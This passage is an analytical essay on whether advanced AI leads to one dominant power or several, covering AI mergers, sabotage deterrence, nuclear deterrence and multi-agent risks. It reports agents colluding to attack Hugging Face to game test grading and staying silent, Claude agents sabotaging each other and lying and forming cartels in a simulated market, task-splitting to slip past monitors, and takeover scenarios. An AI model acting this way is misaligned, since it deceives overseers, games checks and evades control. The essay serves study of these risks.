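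These design problems are solvable, but merging also requires predicting what the successor will do. Nobody can yet read a language model's goals reliably from its weights, so two AI systems built like today's would have to solve a problem that their own developers have not. Each would also have to verify that the other had not hidden a copy of itself.

The *AI 2027* scenario shows how AI systems might merge if they overcame these obstacles. In its darker ending, the leading American and Chinese systems pursue their own aims and secretly reach an agreement. They design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which their governments believe will enforce a peace treaty. Factories in both countries then make chips that can run only Consensus-1 and that reveal any tampering. The two systems merge without a war, and people lose control of both. The scenario makes Dai's idea easier to picture, but it is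 fiction and not evidence that such a merger is likely.

### Persuasion, and AI with no self to absorb

One AI might also gain control of others by communicating with them. AI agents read web pages, messages and files written by outsiders, and sometimes obey instructions hidden there, a weakness called *prompt injection*. A leading AI could use this to make a rival's agents serve its own goals. It might also bargain with systems that have their own aims by offering them something they want. *AGIs as collectives* points out that a group of cooperating agents can be more capable than any one of its members, and that it might then be useful to think of the group as a single AI.

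Control through persuasion would be fragile, at least at first. A developer that noticed the problem could stop its agents, filter what they read and retrain the model. The developer would remain an independent power unless it had handed so many decisions to its AI that it could no longer notice the problem or intervene.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, rejects the assumption that advanced AI must consist of agents that could merge or be persuaded. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a future in which AI is a collection of many separate services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design chips, and others could automate AI research by developing new services. Such a collection would have no single self that wanted to absorb other systems or avoid being absorbed.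 A company that preferred a rival's translation service could buy it or build a similar one, and the old service would not resist.

Drexler's objection is strongest against the joint successor, which requires two systems with lasting aims of their own. It fits less well with AI agents that work alone for many hours, though people still set most of their tasks. It does not rule out mergers between the owners of AI, because a company or government has aims and could buy up or take over its rivals' services even if those services had none.

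## How governments respond to a front-runner

Governments also take part in the contest between AI systems. If a company pulls ahead, the government of the country where it has its staff and data centres can regulate, punish or seize it. A country that pulls ahead faces others with armies and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. The fifth premise of the single-winner view, that rivals cannot stop the leader, is therefore largely a claim about governments.

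### How far a government controls its own companies

Governments funded the discoveries behind nuclear weapons, space travel and the internet, but most AI funding is private. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal puts American government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Companies understand their systems better than regulators do, so a government may learn of a breakthrough late. Segal thinks a company with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

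In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Segal calls an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. At the time, American forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran. The dispute gives some idea of the present balance of power, since the government could hurt the company but also depended on its product.

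A government that thought one of its companies was weeks away from a decisive advantage would have reason to go much further. It could put its own officials in charge or divert the company's chips to a state project. To escape this, the company would have to hide its progress until its AI could protect it from the state, which would be difficult because it would be buying so many chips and so much electricity.

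### Coalitions against the leading country

Other countries could also combine against the leader. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 per cent. A coalition of every other country, including China, would have had about a third of the American total, too little to win a race on computing power. Many of its members would also be American allies with little wish to join.

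A coalition would be better placed to withhold things the leader needs, such as ASML's machines. For now, the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea are mostly trying to depend less on either great power by becoming strong in chips, energy, data centres or talent. Segal doubts this will give them much independence if AI starts to improve itself and the gap widens.

A follower could also attack the leader's chip supply. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, and could even make China the single dominant power.

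### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The main proposal of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is that states should rely on the threat of sabotage to keep any one state from seizing sole control of superintelligence. The paper calls this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

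Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that one state's bid for superintelligence endangers the others. The state could lose control of its AI, which would put everyone at risk, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it is finished. They are also able to, because training needs enormous data centres that depend on power, cooling and thousands of fragile chips. Once every state understands this, none can expect such a bid to succeed. The three writers think the great powers are already in this position, without having signed an agreement.

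A rival would start with the mildest methods and move up if they failed:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or the power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or their power plants.
5. The rival threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

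The leader could try to bury its data centres, but the three authors expect this to take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Underground computers would be hard to cool and expand, and spies or hackers could still reach them. Rivals could also sabotage the site during excavation.

As in Fearon's case, the weaker side acts early because it expects to become weaker still, but sabotage gives it a less drastic option than war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. None of these targets could have retaliated with a nuclear arsenal like China's or America's, and the attacks did not stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons.

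### Whether the threat would work

Rivals have to notice a dangerous project in time to act. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves consider automated research that is ten times as fast as today's. At that speed, a rival that took three months to notice, decide and act would face progress that would take two and a half years at today's pace. Much of it might be in training methods, which satellite images would not show.

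Their answer is to combine spying with inspections. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand access to each other's data centres. AI inspectors might then examine the code on site and protect the developer's secrets by reporting only whether it was building a forbidden kind of model. The three admit that such inspectors are speculative. Inspections also work only at known sites, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

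Even a state that sees the danger may not dare to act. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, especially while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A threat of war would then be most believable when it might be too late to carry out.

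Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that missiles would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to prepare more cyberattacks. But a ruined training run might set the victim back only a few months, so the rival would have to succeed repeatedly against people watching for sabotage. Training also often goes wrong by itself, which helps hide an attack, but a victim that blames bad luck won't take it as a warning and will try again.

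Sabotage might also lead to war. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lets any state that feels threatened attack, so its effects depend on how many states can. If five states each independently had a 20 per cent chance of attacking a given project, the chance of at least one attack would be about 67 per cent. Having more potential attackers would discourage a bid for dominance, but it would also make a mistaken attack on a harmless project more likely.

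To reduce this danger, the three authors propose that states agree in public on what each step of the ladder means, build data centres far from cities and leave ordinary AI services alone. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. For the same reason, they recommend security that would keep out well-financed terrorists but not a great power's best spies. Stronger security would stop the lower steps of the ladder from working and leave only missiles.

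This advice is hard to follow. A company that leaves its systems open to Chinese sabotage also leaves its best model open to Chinese theft, so it would give up part of its lead for stability. Its government would have to believe that the other side was leaving itself equally exposed.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect the stand-off to last for decades. They hope that states will develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision once they are richer and less hostile. They would like to keep the risk close to the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

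MAIM gives states a reason not to announce a bid for dominance or to build one enormous, obvious project. It is much weaker against hidden or very fast bids, which are the most likely to produce a single winner.

### Nuclear forces as a limit on dominance

If sabotage fails, a rival with nuclear weapons may still be impossible to overrule. Sam Winter-Levy made this point in reply to Davidson, and he and his colleague Nikita Lalwani explained it at length to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. The rival needs a *second-strike capability*, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Other states can outspend and outgun a state that has it, and press it hard on minor matters, but they can't safely threaten its territory or its government's survival.

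AI could help an attacker remove a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike by finding and destroying all its weapons at once, by cutting the links between its leaders and their forces, or by shooting down the missiles that survive. The first is extremely hard because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI would be more useful against missile launchers that move by road, because it could search huge numbers of satellite images for them. But the defender can respond with cheap measures such as decoys, netting over roads and faster trucks.

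The attacker also has to find and destroy nearly every weapon. Suppose a country has ten submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 per cent chance for each launcher. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 22 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.99 per cent against each target. One missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

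Nobody could rehearse such an attack against the real target, so a president would have to rely on the system's prediction that it would work. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that many presidents would. They add that the United States did not win in Vietnam or against the Taliban despite its technological superiority.

The argument is weakest on the communication links between leaders and weapons. The calculation above treats each submarine and launcher as a separate problem, but one successful cyberattack on a shared command network could cut off many of them at once. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this perhaps the most plausible route. The attacker would still have to rely on malware it had never tested on the real network, and commanders might have other ways to send orders.

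The other weak point is a very fast takeoff, because AI could improve faster than threatened states can adapt, and armed forces adapt slowly. Rivals would notice an ocean filled with sensors or a vast missile defence, but they might not realise they needed to respond if an existing intelligence agency became much better at analysing the data it already had. Winter-Levy replies that the attacker's forces also need time to test new methods and plan an operation with thousands of steps.

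Experts disagree about how much superintelligence would threaten nuclear forces. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect these forces even from a superintelligence, while Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh compare its powers to those people ascribe to gods. Rendall and colleagues add that people guessing at its methods may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. That is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would find the submarines.

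Nuclear forces are probably the strongest obstacle to a unipolar outcome, at least for AI that exists or seems close. But they directly protect only a few states. Companies and universities have no nuclear forces, and most countries can rely only on an ally's, if any. A leader could therefore overrule nearly everyone else and still face two or three other poles.

Nuclear deterrence also assumes that the opponent fears retaliation. A government fears for its cities and its own survival, but an AI acting for itself might care only about its computers and have copies in many places.

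### The three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues use these points in a wider case against an American race for superintelligence. The United States might lose the race, it might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI. They think losing control could be the worst outcome, because all countries would lose together.

Besides deliberate attacks on data centres, they worry that a race would put pressure on states to let AI make military decisions, perhaps including whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly automated that decision, and a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to copy it. Fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire, even if the fear were mistaken. In their earlier paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a preventive war is especially plausible if the front-runner can't credibly promise not to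 use its AI to dominate others.

Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead would make the United States safer, because it could use part of that lead to work on safety and then negotiate from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the lead was large enough, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead this way.

They think there is still time to avoid a race because China does not yet seem to be in one. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created and promoted the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely by themselves. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China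 under certain conditions.

This evidence is useful, but it covers only what China says and does in public, and a state racing in secret would try to look much the same. Chinese companies could also keep following American ones closely even if China hasn't chosen superintelligence as a goal. The paper's advice that countries share methods for keeping AI under control holds up either way, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. The United States once did something similar when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

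### One project or several

A government that wants its own companies to stop racing each other could put them into one project. The companies would no longer have to cut corners to beat a domestic competitor, and the government would have fewer sites to guard and inspect. Pooling their chips could also give the project a lead, and it could use that time for safety work.

Having only one project also reduces the chance that a careless developer causes a disaster. If five companies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 per cent. With a single, equally careful project, the risk would be 5 per cent. But that project might be less careful, since no competitor with similar AI could check its claims.

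The strongest reason for keeping several projects is that they divide power. If an official or executive tried to misuse one company's AI, other companies with systems nearly as good could expose the attempt or help resist it. If all the best AI were in one project, the few people who ran it would have no such opponents.

A merger could also make the international race worse. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that such a programme could go wrong because satellites would easily detect its compound, many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens, and China would respond before the programme produced results.

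Several governments could instead run one international project. There would be a single developer, but power would remain divided among the members, provided that none could overrule the others. This would be hard to guarantee, because members would need to be sure that nobody was running a second project in secret, and the country that hosted the data centres might be able to seize them. Stalin's rejection of the Baruch plan shows how hard it is to get rivals to accept such terms.

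*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, tries to compare numerically one state's bid for a decisive advantage with arrangements that leave several states in power. Examples of such arrangements are an international project and a MAIM stand-off that lasts until a treaty.

| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
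| One state dominates | 67% | 25% | 17% |
| Several states keep their power | 33% | 75% | 25% |

The remaining 58 per cent is the chance that AI or its misuse destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. The ranking depends on these figures, which are one person's guesses. If a bid for dominance avoided catastrophe half the time, domination by one state would become the more likely of the two good outcomes, at 33 per cent. The post is more useful for pointing out that the two aims require opposite policies. A state seeking dominance needs secrecy and speed, while shared power requires openness and inspections that would ruin a secret bid.

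A forced merger of the American companies seems likely to do more harm than good at present. It would end the race between them, but it would also concentrate power in the United States and alarm China, which public evidence suggests is only about six months behind. A common limit on the computing power used for AI research, as in Gan's model, could slow the companies without merging them.

### What governments and companies did in autumn 2026

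Governments took much smaller steps than any of these. The accord between the White House and AI companies that autumn was voluntary, so it gave the government no new legal power over them. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, and Wang published an essay on 22 November about the danger of losing control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. President Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, but also said "we have to watch it".

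After a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China each announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI".

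Accidents had made it obvious that the US and China needed a channel of communication. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that one had got into a government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government could convince the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack. This matters for MAIM too, because a runaway agent in a Chinese data centre could be mistaken for American sabotage. A hotline would help after a real accident, but a state could also use it to pass off secret sabotage as an accident.

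Neither government said in its September statement what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

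Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer. It says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. It would be hard to hold either side to an unwritten understanding that they describe differently, and the understanding would not limit how capable their AI becomes.

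Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also says, in an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for the president to approve talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the obstacle is that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both observations fit Roussel and colleagues' result that a comfortable leader has more reason to hold back than the rival behind it. McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

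## Whether many strong AI systems stay separate, and whether that is safer

If no leader outgrows, disables or absorbs the others, several strong AI systems will coexist. This protects people from a single ruler only while it lasts, and the systems may be more alike than you would expect from the number of companies building them.

### Whether a multipolar outcome would last

A multipolar world can turn into a singleton, a world controlled by one agent, but the reverse is much harder. *Paths to singleton* explains that an agent that controls everything has both the motive and the means to stop a rival from appearing. A multipolar world therefore lasts only if every attempt to take control of it fails.

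A multipolar world can always collapse into a singleton, but how likely it is to do so eventually depends on how the risk changes over time. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a year, the world has about a 37 per cent chance of still being multipolar after a century and almost none after a thousand years. If the risk instead starts at 2 per cent a year and halves every decade, because the poles learn to deter each other, the world has about a two-thirds chance of staying multipolar for ever.

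The one-way argument also assumes that a singleton cannot break up. Bostrom's definition nearly guarantees this, but a real government or AI might not meet that definition. Empires have often split when governors or generals pursued their own aims, and copies of one AI may also come into conflict if they have different instructions.

Trade gives a stronger AI a reason to leave a weaker one alone. Suppose the stronger AI gains 10 units from trading. Seizing the weaker AI's computers would bring in 30 but involve losses of 25 from effort and damage, for a net gain of 5, so the stronger AI trades. If better methods of attack cut those losses to 15, the net gain from seizing the computers rises to 15, and trade no longer protects the weaker AI.

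Specialisation helps a pole stay separate if its strength is hard to take over. A conqueror can easily reuse general-purpose chips, but a firm like ASML, whose secrets are partly in its engineers' heads, is worth more as a supplier than it would be if captured. *Paths to singleton* adds that a threatened AI could deliberately make its hardware or algorithms useless to anyone who captured them.

Specialisation can also leave a strong AI exposed. One that has put all its effort into production may have neglected defence, and a weaker AI that retools for fighting could then seize its resources. The AIs would all be better off trading, but the first to arm gains an advantage, so each has to put some resources into defence.

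The other main protection is a balance of power. Suppose three poles hold 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the world's resources. The largest could defeat either of the others in a one-on-one fight, but taking one over would give it 70 per cent and leave the last pole nearly helpless. The two smaller poles therefore have good reason to fight together from the start, while they hold 60 per cent between them. *Paths to singleton* describes a wider version of this, in which many agents agree to punish anyone who seizes resources by force.

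The smaller poles have to form a coalition before the largest one outgrows them combined. If the largest pole doubled its resources while the others did not grow, it would have 80 units against their combined 60. Each small pole may also delay, hoping the other will do the resisting. A balance of power is therefore most fragile during a fast takeoff, when one pole can gain a majority before the rest have agreed to act together. If progress later slowed as technology approached its physical limits, the poles would have more time to react, and the yearly risk of collapse would probably fall.

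### Why counting developers overstates independence

In mid-2026 nine companies had a model within about a year of the top score. These companies train on much of the same internet text, use many of the same published methods, hire each other's staff and rely on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing. A fault in any of these shared inputs could affect most of the field at once. A company that distils a rival's model may copy its flaws along with its capabilities.

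Researchers can partly measure how separate AI models are by checking whether they make the same mistakes. Good models often agree because both are right, so agreement on wrong answers is more informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined three sets of models, the largest with 349, and found substantial agreement between models when both were wrong. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. More accurate models had more errors in common, especially when both models in a pair were accurate.

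If that pattern holds at the frontier, the most capable systems may be the least independent. A less worrying explanation is that accurate models fail mainly on hard or badly written questions, and a faulty answer key would make two good models look wrong in the same way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for this explanation too. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several versions of Claude on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models got the same six questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and Claude chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. But one comparison included only 12 questions that both models missed, and its result was not statistically significant.

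*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. This measure combines how often the models fail together with how often their answers match when they do.

Suppose two models each miss 30 out of 100 questions with four options. If their errors are unrelated, they will both miss about nine of the same questions and choose the same wrong option on about three. At least one will be wrong on about 51, so the score is 3 out of 51, or 6 per cent. If they instead miss 20 of the same questions and choose the same wrong option on 15, the score is 15 out of 40, or 38 per cent. Each model is as accurate as before, but the second is much less useful as a check on the first.

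All this evidence comes from exam questions. Two models could get the same chemistry question wrong and still behave very differently when they have a chance to seize power. Shared errors are a reason to doubt that ten developers are making ten independent attempts at safe AI, but they aren't enough to determine how many independent attempts there are.

### What hundreds of copies did in July 2026

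Systems from a single developer are even less independent, because one model can run as thousands of copies. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far of how copies behave together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 made contact with each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI's test would be marked. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined it.

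In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tests to get information for the others. One agent became an important organiser and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

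Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that there was no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. If each of the 533 agents had been able to raise the alarm and had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that none did would have been about 0.5 per cent. The copies therefore provided far fewer than 533 separate safeguards.

However, many of the agents that made contact had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually willing to join. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests. It believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more likely to defer to each other.

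Copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved similarly, coordinating across separate tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anderson reports. But there is still no sign that systems from rival companies would cooperate as readily. In a summary of the OpenAI findings, Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and identifies an unreleased OpenAI model as the main one involved, so the agents ran on different models from the same company.

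Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that even the investigators relied on one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search the records, because reading them all by hand would have taken far too long. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Anderson recommends that developers monitor AI with different models, ideally from different families. The research on shared errors suggests that this would help but would not remove every blind spot the models share.

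Copies don't always cooperate. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, several Claude agents worked on the same program with slightly different goals, such as converting it into different programming languages. They tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-copying malware.

The agents in July mostly shared the goal of passing tests they could not pass honestly, while the agents in Anthropic's experiment had goals that could not all succeed. Whether copies act together therefore seems to depend heavily on their goals. Copies of one model that serve rival governments might stay apart, and different models with a common interest might combine. The systems would not be poles in either case while their owners could still switch them off.

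### What a 10 per cent chance becomes with twenty systems

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several superintelligent systems would probably be safer for people than one. They imagine that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being *aligned*, meaning that it shares human aims. If one system takes over, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned, but if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be.

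If each of twenty independent systems has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. The chance that at least one is aligned is therefore about 88 per cent. If all twenty are effectively the same system, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one is aligned falls to 10 per cent.

One aligned system among twenty may be too weak to protect anyone. The next table shows how the chances change if people need several aligned systems. The middle column assumes four groups of five identical systems.

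| Aligned systems needed | Twenty independent systems | Four groups of five | Twenty identical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 34% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 34% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 34% | 10% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

On average, two of the twenty systems are aligned in every column. Independence makes it much more likely that at least one system is aligned, but much less likely that many are. So the 88 per cent figure is reassuring only if a small minority of aligned systems can keep people safe. If safety requires half of the systems to be aligned, twenty identical systems give people a far better chance than twenty independent ones.

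Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people could gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states often do, even if only a minority of AI systems shared their aims. But small states have something to offer their partners, such as territory or soldiers. People would need to offer something useful to powerful AI systems that those systems could not easily take or produce themselves.

The safety of having many systems also depends on how much harm one hostile system can do. Suppose developers become much better at alignment, and each system has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. A lone system would then be safe nine times out of ten. But if there are twenty independent systems, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe by itself, all twenty have to be aligned, and the chance of that is only 12 per cent. Having many systems is therefore an advantage when the aligned ones can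 contain the others, and a serious disadvantage when attacking is much easier than defending.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between AI systems could kill human bystanders even if many of the systems were aligned, and that if such wars were likely enough, people might be safer gambling once on a single ruler. The risk of war would also recur. If it carried a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, the 88 per cent chance of having at least one ally would fall to about a 12 per cent chance of having one and surviving a century, only slightly better than the 10 per cent chance that a lone system would be an ally.

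Making the systems more varied also has mixed effects. Variety hinders attackers and makes it less likely that all the systems fail together. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that a single alignment method might then not work for every system. Encouraging more projects also makes it harder for governments to ban dangerous AI or to find and disable it.

### Failures that arise between systems

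Even aligned systems can produce bad results together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems loyal to different people can still fight if those people's interests conflict. It divides the failures into *miscoordination*, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; *conflict*, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and *collusion*, where agents cooperate when they are supposed to compete or work separately.

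Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with an experiment in which AI drivers fail to coordinate when they have not practised together. Two sensible rules for giving way can cause a crash if each driver follows a different one. The agents in the July incident also coordinated imperfectly: they developed rules for sharing equipment, but still duplicated work and sometimes got in each other's way. This kind of failure could make a hostile group of AI systems less dangerous, but could also cause accidents among systems that run power grids or hospitals.

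In Anthropic's experiment, agents with clashing goals came into conflict over something as minor as a programming language, though nobody had told them to attack each other. Rival companies and armies will give their agents goals that clash far more seriously. But the agents in the experiment worked inside one shared program, where each could easily damage the others' work. Separate computers and clear rules about who may change what would remove some opportunities for sabotage.

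The July attack was partly a case of collusion, since OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone. A clearer commercial example comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anderson reports that Claude lied, threatened rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic blamed its recent efforts to train Claude to do well in business and to resist hostile agents. Training it to resist exploitation had apparently also made it more willing to exploit others.

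Testing each system alone would miss much of this. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists collusion, cascading failures and information leaks among the dangers that single-agent tests cannot predict. Anderson gives an example from 2025, when a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each agent could do its part without revealing the whole plan to the monitoring system. The problem would be worse if the agents came from different companies, because no company could see all the parts.

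### Whether people could correct early mistakes

The best practical argument for a multipolar world may be that it allows trial and error, which engineers usually need to get complicated technology right. As long as no system can take over, developers can study the failures of early systems and build better ones. If the first very capable system does take over, its builders will have had only one chance to get its aims right.

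Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market, shows how such a correction can work. When Anthropic developed Claude Opus 4.8, it removed the training it had blamed for an earlier model's bad behaviour there, and Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared. The earlier model had cost nobody real money, and Anthropic was free to change the next version.

The July incident is a less encouraging example. OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without realising what it was, and the agents later set it up again. Developers can learn from a failure only if they notice it, survive it and can still change the system. Mother Jones reports that Cotra, one of the investigators, felt the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover and was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. That is her personal judgement, but she had seen more of the evidence than most people.

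Competition also makes flawed AI systems harder to correct. A company that withdraws a flawed model may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same flaw, and a government may hesitate to switch off a military system while its opponent keeps one running. Security defences that stop a hostile AI from disabling its rivals would also stop a friendly AI from disabling a hostile one, so people would have to live with dangerous systems they could not remove.

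### Losing control without a culprit

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described this kind of multipolar failure in 2021. In his story, companies automate one job after another, including management, because companies that automate outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and less with people. Eventually they use up things that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, and by then nobody can stop them. Shutting down one company would not help, because its competitors would take over its business.

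A small difference in growth rates could be enough to shift control. Suppose half of an economy keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other half lets AI decide and grows by 15 per cent. After 30 years, the cautious half's share of the economy has fallen to 21 per cent. Its owners are much richer than before but control far less of what happens.

Dan Hendrycks argued more generally in 2023 that natural selection requires only that AI systems differ, that later systems inherit traits from earlier ones, and that some traits help a system spread. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that are good at gaining influence and that put their own spread ahead of people's interests. Hammond and colleagues also list selection pressures among the causes of multi-agent failures.

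But people still do most of the selecting. Farmers bred tame cattle from dangerous wild animals, and Anthropic removed the training that had produced a dishonest AI trader. Selection will favour safe systems as long as customers, developers or regulators can recognise unsafe ones and are willing to reject them even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Selection becomes dangerous when a harmful trait is hard to see, or when the trait makes money for the people who choose the system and hurts somebody else.

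Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that even gradual AI progress could permanently disempower humanity, a process they called *gradual disempowerment*. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives both a reason to look after people. That reason weakens if AI takes over these roles. Economic and political losses can reinforce each other, since people with less economic power find it harder to defend their political rights, and a government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to protect their income.

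Citizens could resist by protecting their votes and acquiring shares in AI companies while they still have the power to do both. A single world government would not solve the problem, because with obedient AI it would need its citizens no more than competing governments would, and its citizens could not move to another country. It could, however, decide to protect people without falling behind a rival, whereas competing states would need an agreement to do the same.

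Agreements are easier to reach among a few parties than among many. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that people could survive with several superintelligences under human control if there were only a handful, run by a few governments. One reason is that each additional owner might misuse its system. If each owner had a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the risk over ten years would be 33 per cent with four owners and 87 per cent with twenty. But having few systems also weakens Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument, because if four independent systems each had a 10 per cent chance of being an ally to people, the chance of having at least one ally would be only 34 per cent.
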